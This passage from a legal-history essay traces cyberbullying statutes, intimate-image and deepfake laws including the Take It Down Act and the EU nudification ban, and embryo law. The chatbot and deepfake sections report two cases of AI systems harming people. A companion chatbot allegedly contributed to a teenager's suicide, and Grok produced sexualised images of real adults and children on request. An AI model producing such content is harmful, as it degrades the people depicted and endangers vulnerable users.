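Judge Smith, in dissent, thought a few deletions would be enough to save the law. The court had previously upheld a ban on telephone calls made to harass or annoy someone with "no purpose of legitimate communication", and he saw no reason to treat similar wording differently here. His analogy has some force, but a post, unlike a harassing call to one unwilling person, addresses everyone who chooses to read it, so the same wording restricts much more public discussion when it applies to the internet.

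County legislators passed a new law in September 2014 with only four votes against. They were trying to follow the court's guidance, according to Spotlight News' *Albany County OKs new cyberbully law* (2014). The law protects only minors and exempts speech on matters of public concern, according to its findings (Albany County, 2014). It applies only if the sender intends to inflict emotional harm. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group that had brought Marquan M.'s case, objected that the county had acted hastily and should have relied on the state's school law.

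The replacement is much narrower but may still be too broad. The version in the Troy Record (2014) covers "private or personal information" about a minor, not only sexual information. Two years later, judges in another state found fault with very similar wording.

### North Carolina and the meaning of "torment"

North Carolina passed its cyberbullying statute in 2009. One clause made it a crime to post "private, personal, or sexual information pertaining to a minor" with intent to "intimidate or torment" a minor. In 2011 a pupil at Southern Alamance High School posted a screenshot of a sexual text message that a classmate, Dillion Price, had sent him by mistake. Robert Bishop, another pupil, commented that the message was "excessively homoerotic" and called people pathetic for taking the internet so seriously. Others added insults over several posts. Price's mother later found him crying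 and hitting himself in the head, and called the police. A jury convicted Bishop in 2014.

An appeal court upheld the conviction, reasoning that the statute regulated the act of posting, which is conduct, and affected speech only incidentally. The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *State v. Bishop* (2016). It held that posting words on the internet is speech and that, because the statute applied only to certain subjects, prosecutors had to show that it was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling purpose. The court accepted that protecting children from bullying is such a purpose, but found that the statute restricted far more speech than that purpose required.

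The minor did not have to suffer any harm, or even know about the post. The statute did not define "torment", and the state's lawyers suggested that it included annoying or pestering someone. They defined "personal" information as anything relating to a particular person. Under these definitions, posting almost any fact about a teenager could be a crime if the writer meant to annoy them. The requirement of intent therefore did little to limit the offence. The court doubted that teenagers needed the criminal law to protect them from annoyance online.

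As far as Justin Patchin of the Cyberbullying Research Center knew, this was the first time a state supreme court had struck down a state criminal law on cyberbullying. But the court struck down only one provision, as Welty notes in *Cyberbullying Statute Struck Down*. Another clause forbids building a fake profile with intent to intimidate or torment a minor, which closely resembles what Drew was accused of. That clause uses the same undefined verbs, though, and *North Carolina State Supreme Court Strikes Down Cyberbullying Statute* (2016), on Eric Goldman's blog, considers the rest of the statute doubtful too.

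### Nova Scotia tries the civil courts

In April 2013 Rehtaeh Parsons, a seventeen-year-old in Nova Scotia, died after a suicide attempt. Other teenagers had circulated a photograph of an alleged sexual assault on her and harassed her for months. Within weeks the province passed the Cyber-safety Act, Canada's first separate statute on cyberbullying, according to York University's *Crouch v Snell or* (2015). The Act let victims sue for damages and made parents share liability for what their children did, as Gowling WLG's *Constitutional challenges bring an end to Canada's only provincial cyberbullying-specific legislation* (2016) explains. Victims could also ask a justice of the peace for a protection order, and anyone who disobeyed it could face a fine of up to $5,000 or six months in prison.

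The definition covered electronic communications intended to harm someone's health, emotional well-being, self-esteem or reputation, or that "ought reasonably" to be expected to do so. Distress or humiliation alone was enough. The Act offered no defences, so a person could be liable for a true statement on a matter of public importance.

The case that ended the Act involved two adults. Giles Crouch obtained a protection order against Robert Snell, his former business partner, over Snell's social media posts. Snell argued that the Act violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects freedom of expression but allows reasonable limits on it. In December 2015 a judge of the province's Supreme Court agreed and struck down the whole Act.

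He accepted that preventing cyberbullying was important, but found that the definition covered private messages, truthful speech and political discussion. He also objected to the procedure, which required victims to apply without telling the other person, even when there was no emergency and that person's identity was known. The justice of the peace could therefore restrict someone's speech before hearing that person's side. The government asked for twelve months to amend the Act, but he refused because people's rights would be violated in the meantime.

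Nova Scotia's legislature passed a replacement, the *Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act*, in 2017, and it took effect in July 2018. Under the Act, a communication counts as cyberbullying only if it harms or is likely to harm someone's health or well-being, and the sender either maliciously intended the harm or was reckless about the risk. Victims apply to a judge and normally have to notify the other person. The Act also includes defences borrowed from libel law, such as fair comment on a matter of public interest. In 2020 a judge awarded $85,000 under the Act to a woman whose former husband and his partner had attacked her on Facebook during a family dispute.

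Adults have continued to use a law that legislators passed mainly with teenagers in mind. In *Fraser v. Crossman* (2022), a man who represented himself asked the province's Supreme Court for orders and damages. One reason adults use the law is that a civil remedy requires time and persistence, which a frightened child may not have. The second Act reduced the first Act's unfairness to the accused, but it also made help slower to get.

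### New Zealand and Ireland: intent and harm

New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act, passed in 2015, makes it an offence to post a message with the intention of causing harm. Prosecutors also have to show that the message would have harmed an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position, and that it did harm the victim. The Act defines harm as serious emotional distress, and it does not create an offence called cyberbullying. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of NZ$50,000.

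Most complaints instead go first to Netsafe, a non-profit organisation that tries to settle the dispute by giving advice, negotiating or asking a website to remove the post. If that fails, the victim can ask a court to order a removal, a correction or an apology. The court considers ten principles, including not making false allegations and not disclosing sensitive personal facts. Breaking a principle is not a crime in itself, so the Act can use fairly broad language for the civil remedies and a much narrower definition for the offence.

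Ireland's law is known as Coco's Law, after Nicole Fox, a young woman who died in 2018 after years of abuse in person and online. Her mother, Jackie Fox, campaigned for it. The Act of 2020 makes it a crime to send or publish a threatening or grossly offensive message with intent to cause harm, punishable by up to two years in prison. A single message is enough, whereas the older offence of harassment required persistent behaviour. The Act also raised the maximum sentence for harassment to ten years and added offences for sharing intimate images. Prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to charge anyone under seventeen, so a quarrel between classmates is less likely to end in court.

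Unlike North Carolina's statute, New Zealand's offence requires actual harm. Ireland's does not, but the message must be threatening or grossly offensive. The phrase "grossly offensive" is still vague, because people disagree about what it covers. The British government proposed an offence based on causing psychological harm, then dropped it in 2022 after critics argued that it would punish people for giving offence. New Zealand's Act has faced a weaker test than the American laws, because New Zealand's courts cannot strike down a statute for violating free speech.

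If these offences are drafted narrowly enough to survive in court, they may not cover the case that led people to demand them. A prosecutor in New Zealand would have to prove that someone in Drew's position meant to cause serious emotional distress. Drew's own jury did not find even recklessness proved, though the charge also required outrageous conduct.

Recklessness is a possible compromise, and Nova Scotia adopted it in 2017. The US Supreme Court chose it for threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he did not know. The Court held that prosecutors must show he was aware that people might take his messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway. The First Amendment does not protect threats, however, so the ruling does not mean that a state could punish insults on the same basis.

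### Do anti-bullying laws work?

Most research concerns the laws that tell schools what to do. *Associations Between Antibullying Policies and Bullying in 25 States* (Hatzenbuehler, Schwab-Reese and colleagues, 2015) compared 63,635 high-school students' answers to a 2011 survey with the contents of each state's law. In states whose laws included at least one feature recommended by the federal Department of Education, the odds of being bullied were 24 per cent lower, and the odds of being cyberbullied were 20 per cent lower. If 20 per cent of students would otherwise have been bullied, a 24 per cent reduction in the odds would lower that share to about 16 per cent. Lower odds were most consistently associated with laws that defined their scope, described the forbidden behaviour and required school districts to adopt policies.

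The survey covered only one year, so it cannot show that the laws caused the difference. States that pass detailed laws may already have had less bullying or more attentive schools.

A better design compares changes over time in states that passed laws with changes in states that had not yet done so. Sabia and Bass (2017) used this method in *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Work?* and found that anti-bullying laws in general had little effect. But laws that required strong and comprehensive school policies were associated with falls of 8 to 12 per cent in bullying and 7 to 13 per cent in school violence.

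In *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers*, Rees, Sabia and Kumpas (2022) applied a similar method to student surveys and death records. They found less bullying, depression and suicidal thinking after states passed anti-bullying laws, especially among girls and among gay, lesbian and bisexual students. The suicide rate among girls aged fourteen to eighteen fell by 13 to 16 per cent relative to other states.

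That last result is surprisingly large. If bullying fell evenly by about 10 per cent, that drop could reduce suicides by at most 10 per cent, even if bullying caused every one of them. The laws may have had a bigger effect on girls or on the worst cases, or helped in other ways, such as by prompting schools to notice distressed students. These states may also have introduced other measures at the same time. The finding is encouraging, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

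Bullying is also hard to measure, because a law can change what students report. *Evaluation of Iowa's Anti-Bullying Law* (Ramirez et al., 2016) examined about 253,000 survey responses from before and after the state's 2007 law. Reports of most kinds of bullying rose in the first year and later fell, but not below their original level. The researchers suggested that students had become better at recognising bullying. Reports of cyberbullying did not follow this pattern. Students also said that teachers intervened less often than before.

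About 16 per cent of American high-school students reported electronic bullying in both 2011 and 2021. This does not prove that the laws failed, since far more teenagers had smartphones by the end of the decade. None of these studies isolates the effect of criminal penalties. The best evidence supports requiring schools to act, which rarely raises the constitutional problems that defeated the criminal laws.

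### Harassment by chatbot

A person who uses a chatbot to harass someone is usually subject to the same rules as a person who writes the messages himself. In 2025 a Massachusetts man pleaded guilty to federal cyberstalking charges after a long campaign against a university professor. As part of that campaign, he gave chatbots her personal details so that they would pose as her and invite strangers to her home. The federal statute punishes an online course of conduct that is intended to harass or intimidate and causes substantial emotional distress. The man had the required intent himself, so prosecutors did not need a new offence to cover his use of chatbots.

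The offences in New Zealand and Ireland are harder to apply when a chatbot produces abuse that nobody asked for, because there may be no person with the required intention, as with break-ins by AI agents. Victims have turned to civil claims instead. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character Technologies, the company behind a chatbot service, after her fourteen-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of its characters and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims and declined at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. She allowed the mother to argue that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the mother was right.

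A product claim depends on whether the company sold something unreasonably dangerous, so the court doesn't have to decide what the chatbot intended. Since January 2026, a California statute has also required operators of companion chatbots to maintain safeguards against output that encourages suicide, and users harmed by a violation can sue.

These rules all protect human beings, and none makes it an offence to insult a chatbot. But a statute's wording can cover more than legislators intended. Albany County's first law protected "any minor or person", and Graffeo read those words to include companies. If AI systems had been legal persons, the same law would arguably have made it a crime to send one a message meant to annoy it.

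## Intimate images and deepfakes: a new offence in about twenty years

When Albany County tried to save part of its first cyberbullying law, it asked the court to keep the words on sexual photographs. A ban on publishing someone's intimate picture without consent restricts much less speech than a ban on tormenting people, and American courts have usually upheld such bans. The first federal law still came 21 years after the first state law, partly because many people blamed the victims.

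### Pictures that victims had taken or shared

The problem is older than the internet. In 1980 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a nude photograph of LaJuan Wood, a Texas woman. A neighbour had stolen it from her home and sent it in with a forged consent form. In 1984 a federal appeal court upheld her $150,000 award because the magazine had falsely presented her as a willing contributor.

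People who had shared a picture with a partner met with less sympathy than Wood, whose picture had been stolen. Holly Jacobs, a graduate student in Florida, found her pictures on many websites after a relationship ended. By her account, police told her they could do little because she was an adult and had given her boyfriend the pictures. In 2012 she started a campaign for new laws.

In January 2004 New Jersey became the first state to make it a crime to disclose a picture of someone's exposed intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. The maximum sentence was five years. Legislators were mainly worried about hidden cameras, but the law's wording also covered pictures that the subject had posed for. Few states copied it over the next nine years.

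Publishing intimate images without consent became notorious through the website Is Anyone Up?, which Hunter Moore started in 2010. It published nude pictures sent in by former partners and others, often with the name and social media profile of the person pictured. Charlotte Laws, whose daughter appeared on the site in 2012, gathered evidence from other victims and took it to the FBI. Publishing the pictures was not a federal crime. Moore went to prison for hacking and identity theft, because he had paid someone to break into email accounts.

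Other prosecutors found that the old offences did not cover such cases. In New York, Ian Barber was accused of posting nude pictures of his girlfriend on Twitter and sending them to her employer and her sister. In 2014 a judge called the conduct reprehensible but dismissed every charge. One offence required Barber to have contacted the woman herself, and another required him to have obtained the pictures unlawfully. New York did not pass a state law on the subject until 2019.

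Campaigners had to change what people thought consent meant. Law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks compared the victim to a customer who hands a waiter a credit card but hasn't agreed to let him go shopping with it. They also disliked the popular name "revenge porn", which suggests the victim did something to deserve revenge.

### Why the websites were immune

Victims usually wanted the website to remove the picture, even when they could identify who had posted it, but American law gave the website little reason to do so.

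In 1991 a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a libel on one of its forums, because it did not review what appeared there. In 1995 a New York court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher because it removed offensive messages. A company could increase its legal risk by moderating its forums. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A second clause protects services that remove material in good faith.

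Courts read the immunity broadly. In 2014 a Texas appeal court dismissed a claim against GoDaddy by women whose pictures had appeared on a revenge porn site the company hosted.

The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, so some victims turned to copyright. A woman who had taken the picture herself owned the copyright and could send a takedown notice, but if her former partner had taken it, the copyright was his. California's first criminal statute, passed in 2013, by contrast applied only to people who distributed pictures they had taken themselves, so it did not protect someone who had sent a partner a selfie. The legislature corrected this the following year.

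Reddit, Twitter and Google all adopted policies against such pictures in 2015, when about half the states still had no criminal law on them.

### Why judges upheld the new offence

About three states had a criminal law on the subject at the start of 2013, around sixteen by the end of 2014, and 46 by late 2019. Massachusetts passed one in 2024, and South Carolina became the last state to do so in May 2025.

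Some early statutes were too broad. Arizona's 2014 law required neither harm nor an expectation of privacy, and booksellers feared it would cover news photographs and art books. The state agreed not to enforce it and passed a narrower law in 2016.

The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana upheld their states' laws between 2018 and 2022, as did the highest criminal court in Texas. The Vermont judges applied the same strict test that North Carolina's cyberbullying statute had failed. They noted that governments had long restricted the disclosure of private information such as medical records. Vermont's statute also defined the pictures precisely, required an intention to harm, harass or coerce the person shown, and made an exception for matters of public concern. The prosecution still failed because the woman in the pictures had sent them to a man she was not in a relationship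 with, and the court found no evidence that she could reasonably expect him to keep them private.

Illinois went further by not requiring intent to harm. Bethany Austin had found another woman's nude pictures among her fiancé's messages, and after the couple separated she sent them to his family with a letter explaining the breakup. In her case, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law five to two in 2019. The majority treated it as a privacy rule and applied a more lenient test. The dissenting judges objected that it could punish people who meant no harm. Austin is a fair example, since she seems to have wanted mainly to defend herself.

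These laws were easier to defend than bans on bullying because they were based on consent. A jury can decide whether a woman agreed to publication without judging whether a message was cruel or merely rude.

### When the picture is false

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Soon people with no special skill could make similar videos of their classmates.

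The existing statutes did not clearly cover these images. Most depended on an expectation of privacy, but a deepfake reveals nothing private, because the body is not the victim's. The tort of publicising private facts has the same limit. Defamation covers false statements that damage a reputation, which may well include a deepfake that viewers take for real. But someone who labels the video as fake has arguably made no false statement, even though the person depicted may feel almost as humiliated.

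The US Supreme Court had considered a related question in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. It had earlier allowed a ban on child pornography because making the material involves the abuse of real children. In 1996 Congress extended the ban to images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. Justice Kennedy held that the extension was unconstitutional because it covered speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government had argued that abusers might use artificial images to groom children, and that prosecutors might be unable to prove that an image showed a real child. Kennedy answered that the government may not ban lawful speech merely because it resembles unlawful speech or because someone might misuse it.

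Kennedy's reasoning does not protect most deepfakes, because they show an identifiable person. He noted that another part of the law, which nobody had challenged, covered innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual. He thought these were closer to the pictures the Court had allowed Congress to ban, since they affect real children. In 2012 a federal appeal court upheld a $300,000 award against a lawyer who had altered stock photographs of two girls to show in court how hard it is to recognise a fake.

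An offence is therefore better based on the use of a real person's identity in sexual material without consent, whether or not anyone is deceived. Virginia partly adopted this approach in 2019, when it extended its existing statute to falsely created images. France forbids sharing sexual deepfakes without consent even if they are labelled, according to Darik News' *Дания въвежда закон за защита на лицата и гласовете на хората*.

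### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate used an app to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a fourteen-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get them removed. She and other victims then lobbied for a federal law. Since 2022 Congress had let victims sue in federal court over real intimate images, but it had not created a federal crime.

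The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) passed the Senate in February and the House in April, with only two House members voting against it. President Trump signed it on 19 May. It creates separate offences for publishing real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which a reasonable person could not tell from real images. For a real image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. For a forgery, where that requirement would make no sense, they must prove instead that the person did not consent to its publication.

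In both cases, publication is an offence only if it causes harm or is intended to, and if the picture neither concerns a matter of public interest nor shows something the person voluntarily exposed in public. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Agreeing to the creation of a picture does not count as agreeing to its publication.

The offence has gaps. It covers publishing and threatening to publish, but not making a forgery and keeping it. A realistic image with a prominent label might also fall outside the offence, since the test is how the image looks "as a whole". C.A. Goldberg's *everything you need to know about the take it down act*, a guide by a law firm that represents victims, warns that people whose faces are not visible may be unprotected, although the statute does recognise other identifying features, such as a birthmark.

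The second part of the Act deals with platforms. If a victim sends a signed request that identifies the picture and states that it was published without consent, the platform must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Victims cannot use the Act to sue a platform that ignores them.

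Critics fear that platforms will remove too much. Unlike the copyright procedure, the Take It Down Act gives uploaders no way to have a picture restored, and it has no specific penalty for false requests. Platforms are immune from liability for wrongly removing a picture in good faith but risk a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation for wrongly leaving one up, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. A company with two days to decide is therefore safer deleting the picture. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the removal rules may cover more than the criminal offence does. For example, they contain no exception for matters of public concern. Critics can also point to Trump's statement to Congress that he would use the bill himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

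Supporters answer that the rule applies only to nudity and sexual acts. The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) notes that an ordinary swimsuit photograph would probably not qualify, so a politician could not properly use the Act against an unflattering cartoon. Supporters can also cite a 2024 experiment as evidence that companies act faster when the law gives them a reason to. Researchers at the University of Michigan posted fifty AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringements, and X removed all of those within about a day. They reported the rest as non-consensual nudity, and X had removed none of them three weeks later.

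That experiment also partly supports the critics, because it shows how readily a platform complies when it faces liability. Congress could have reduced the risk by letting uploaders object after the picture came down. NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, a statement by a network of American domestic violence organisations, welcomes the Act but warns of risks to survivors' privacy and to protected expression.

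The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites at once, according to Newsroom America. Its chairman had already asked large platforms to give each request a reference number and use digital fingerprints to stop removed pictures from reappearing. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited victims to report companies that had missed the deadline. It is too early to tell how many lawful pictures platforms have deleted, and the Act does not require them to publish figures.

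### How long it took

| | Early harm | First state offence | Federal offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 1980 | 2004, after 24 years | 2025, after another 21 |
| Deepfakes | 2017 | 2019, after 2 years | 2025, after another 6 |

The starting date for real images is somewhat arbitrary. If we count from the launch of Is Anyone Up? in 2010, the federal offence took fifteen years, and New Jersey's statute came before the harm that made people demand such laws.

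The law still responded much faster to deepfakes. By 2017 most states had a statute they could amend, campaign groups existed, and the argument about consent had largely been won. It was also harder to blame the victim, who might have done nothing more than post an ordinary photograph.

### Grok undresses strangers

Around the end of 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot built into the site, would edit photographs of real people on request. Digi24's *Interdicție la nivelul UE pentru imaginile sexuale generate fără consimțământ cu AI* describes realistic images in which adults and children appeared undressed. Users could ask for an edit in a public reply to a woman's post, and Grok would publish the result underneath it.

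Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok helped to generate millions of sexually explicit images without consent. That is probably more than anyone has measured. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, but it counted images of people in bikinis and underwear and could not tell who had consented. Even if only a small fraction of those images were explicit and made without consent, there would still be a great many victims.

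X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then, in mid-January, announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. In February it became an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake without consent or to ask someone else to make one. Parliament had approved the offence the year before, but it came into force sooner because of the scandal. European Pravda's *В Дании рассмотрят законопроект, направленный на защиту лиц и голосов людей* (2026) notes that the European Commission also opened an inquiry into whether Grok was spreading illegal content in the EU.

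The scandal exposed a weakness in laws written for websites that only host what their users upload. Section 230 gives websites immunity only for content that someone else provides. A company whose chatbot draws the picture has at least helped to create it, so the immunity probably does not apply, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on this. The Take It Down Act is also of limited use, because a picture of a woman in a bikini she never wore is degrading but does not show the nudity the Act requires.

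Minnesota passed a law to ban "nudification" tools themselves, and in July 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block it as a violation of free speech. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for the company but thinks the law is so broad that xAI should win. He would like people to shun anyone who uses such tools, and notes that norms take time to form. But a norm that forms years later does little for a victim now, which is a reason to draft a better law rather than wait.

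### The European ban

The EU also acted against the tools by adding a ban to the AI Act, its general law on AI systems. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use in the EU an AI system that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Entrevue reports that the ban covers tools built for the purpose, services that lack adequate safeguards, and people who deliberately use AI in this way. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

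A ban on tools can prevent harm that a removal rule can only limit. It also requires lawmakers to decide how to treat general-purpose systems, because almost any good image model can be misused. The EU bases this decision on whether the provider took adequate precautions. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so companies do not yet know exactly which precautions are adequate.

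Enforcement began slowly. On the ban's first day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* points out that these requests can lead to formal investigations but are not findings of wrongdoing.

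An EU directive on violence against women gives most member states until 14 June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish sexual deepfakes without consent, if the deepfakes are likely to cause serious harm. Denmark is exempt because it has opted out of EU rules on criminal justice.

### Denmark's right to a face and a voice

Denmark has chosen a civil right that covers more than sexual images. The government and six opposition parties agreed on it in June 2025. The start date has slipped repeatedly. Mondaq's *A New Sense Of Self* predicted that the law would be in force by 31 March 2026, but a general election delayed it. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the current bill, L 49, on 8 October 2026. It had its first reading two weeks later and went to a committee, where it remained in November, according to RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana*. The government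 wants it to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The bill would ban publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance, voice or movements without their consent. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law* (2026) explains that the publisher would have to show that the person consented, and that protection would last for fifty years after the person's death. Satire and political criticism would be exempt unless they amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered others. Victims could sue for compensation and removal, but the new right would carry no criminal penalty.

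The Danish bill would add a right to the Copyright Act that is separate from copyright. News reports often say that Danes would own the copyright in their faces, which is misleading because copyright protects only works that people create. The new right resembles the rule New York passed after the flour posters, but it also applies outside advertising.

The choice to use copyright law is controversial. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) records a parliamentary question based on criticism by Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar. Copyright exists to encourage people to share creative work through licences and payment, so it is an odd place for a rule meant to stop sharing. But using it has a practical advantage, because platforms already respond to copyright complaints. In TRT World's *Denmark eyes new law to ban AI deepfakes imitating citizens without consent*, Maria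 Fredenslund, who heads a Danish group that represents creative industries, said that when her group reported a deepfake, platforms asked which rule it broke, and she could not name one.

A clear prohibition in any statute would solve her problem. Putting it in the Copyright Act makes it easier to use the existing complaint systems, but may encourage people to treat their likeness as something to sell. The bill allows a person to withdraw consent to future publication, although a contract may limit this. The right could therefore be less useful to an actor who signs away a digital double in return for a job.

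## Embryos in the laboratory: a technology that created an entity of disputed status

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a procedure in which doctors mix eggs and sperm in a dish and transfer a resulting embryo to a woman's womb a few days later. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Doctors soon learned to freeze spare embryos, which can survive for decades. Legislators had to consider what kind of thing such an embryo was before they could decide whether people may discard it, experiment on it or fight over it in a divorce. The cases of composers, Abigail Roberson and the women in deepfakes raised no such question, because nobody doubted that these people could hold rights. Courts and legislatures only had to decide what other people owed them.

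Existing law did not fit embryos in the laboratory well, because laws about the unborn were written for pregnancies and property law was written for objects that could not develop into a person. In early cases, American courts avoided deciding the embryo's legal status. In 1978 a woman won $50,000 for emotional distress because a doctor had deliberately destroyed the dish in which her eggs were being fertilised. The award implied nothing about the status of what was in the dish. In 1989 a clinic in Virginia refused to send a couple's frozen embryo to California. A federal judge let the couple's claim proceed by assuming, without deciding, that the embryo was property.

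### Britain: the Warnock committee and the Act of 1990

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. In its 1984 report, the committee asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo" instead of saying when a person's life begins. The members thought the question of when life begins only looked factual, and that any answer would mix facts with moral judgements.

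They recommended that the law should give embryos some protection, that nobody should own one, and that a public authority should license clinics and laboratories. Scientists could experiment on an embryo for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Keeping it alive in the laboratory for longer would be a crime.

The committee chose fourteen days mainly because of the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at about that time and marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, and most of its cells will become the placenta and other supporting tissue. The members took the streak as the start of individual development. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had instead suggested seventeen days, when the nervous system begins to form, and other groups preferred the end of implantation in the womb. A limit based on the ability to feel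 pain would have come much later. The members conceded that development is continuous and that there is no biological reason to single out one stage, but they thought the public needed a precise rule.

Three members opposed all research on embryos. Four others opposed creating embryos specially for research, so the committee approved the practice by only nine votes to seven.

Parliament took another six years to legislate. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned for research as a way to prevent inherited disease. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a London team announced the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested to avoid such diseases. MPs voted to allow research by 364 to 193.

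The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 protects embryos without giving them rights. Creating or keeping an embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime. No licence can allow anyone to keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared; under the Act, this is taken to happen within fourteen days, not counting any time it is frozen. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Act requires the consent of both people whose egg and sperm produced the embryo.

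The Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an empty egg. An anti-abortion group argued that cloned human embryos were therefore outside the Act, and in 2001 a judge agreed. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. The House of Lords later held that the Act had always covered cloned embryos, because Parliament had meant to regulate every live human embryo outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other method. Holmes had refused to reason this way about the stolen aeroplane, but the British judges had more justification, since cloning was unforeseen and a gap would have left the most controversial embryos unregulated.

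### Louisiana: the embryo as a juridical person

The Louisiana Legislature (1986) answered the question that Warnock's committee had set aside. Its statute describes an egg fertilised outside the body as "a biological human being" and also as a juridical person, the category that includes companies.

Under the statute, neither the clinic nor the couple can own the embryo, and the couple owe it "a high duty of care". The clinic must give the embryo an identification that entitles the embryo to sue and be sued, and a court can appoint someone to protect its rights. Nobody may sell it, grow it for research or intentionally destroy it while it is viable. If the couple give up their parental rights, another married couple may adopt it for implantation, but neither couple may be paid. Judges must settle disputes in the embryo's best interest.

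This personhood is still very limited. An embryo cannot inherit unless it is later born alive, and it cannot hold clinics liable for good-faith mistakes in freezing or transferring it. Under the original text, an embryo that stopped developing for thirty-six hours was no longer a person, unless it was frozen. Juridical personhood also ended at implantation, when the ordinary law on unborn children began to apply. Because the federal Constitution still protected abortion in 1986, an embryo had more legal protection from deliberate destruction in a freezer than in a womb.

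The right to sue has rarely been used. In 2016 a trust sued in Louisiana in the names of two frozen embryos that the actress Sofía Vergara and her former fiancé had created in California. A Louisiana judge dismissed the case because the state's courts had no jurisdiction over it.

The ban on destruction has affected far more people. IVF usually produces more embryos than a couple need, and under the ban someone has to store the rest indefinitely. Axios' *How Louisiana IVF clinics have worked around an embryo destruction ban* (2024) reports that clinics have avoided this problem by sending embryos to other states. According to News From The States, three of Louisiana's four clinics require patients to store embryos elsewhere, which adds to the cost of an already expensive treatment. Couples can then discard the embryos under another state's law, so the statute has mostly moved their destruction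 out of Louisiana.

The legislature revised the statute in 2025. WWNO (2025), a New Orleans radio station, reported that the House passed the bill by 82 votes to 14. It became law in June without the governor's signature, according to Plural Policy's *SB 156* (2025). Embryos had already been juridical persons for almost forty years, although the station described the bill as redefining them that way. The main changes were practical. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Human embryo; in vitro fertilization; definition* (2025), clinics must presume that an embryo is viable and cannot declare otherwise in the first seventy-two hours. Only the intended parents may decide how a viable embryo is used, and IVF contracts may not allow its intentional destruction, according to the Bossier Press-Tribune.

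Nearly everything the law has achieved comes from its ban on destroying embryos. A legislature could pass the same ban without mentioning personhood, as legislatures do when they protect old buildings. The personhood label may still matter politically, because a later legislature that lifted the ban would appear to be taking rights away from someone.

### Tennessee: neither person nor property

Mary Sue and Junior Davis had been through five tubal pregnancies, a failed adoption and six attempts at IVF, which cost them $35,000. In December 1988 a Knoxville clinic fertilised nine of her eggs, transferred some and froze the remaining seven embryos. Junior filed for divorce two months later. Mary Sue wanted to use the embryos, but he did not. The couple had signed no agreement about spare embryos, because the clinic was moving and could not find its consent forms.

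At the trial the French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune called the embryos "tiny persons" and the freezer a "concentration can". The doctor who had treated the couple testified that the accepted word for the first fourteen days of development was "preembryo". The judge accepted that the embryos were children and gave Mary Sue custody on the ground that being born was in their best interest. An appeal court rejected the judge's view and gave the couple joint control, but did not explain what would happen if they continued to disagree.

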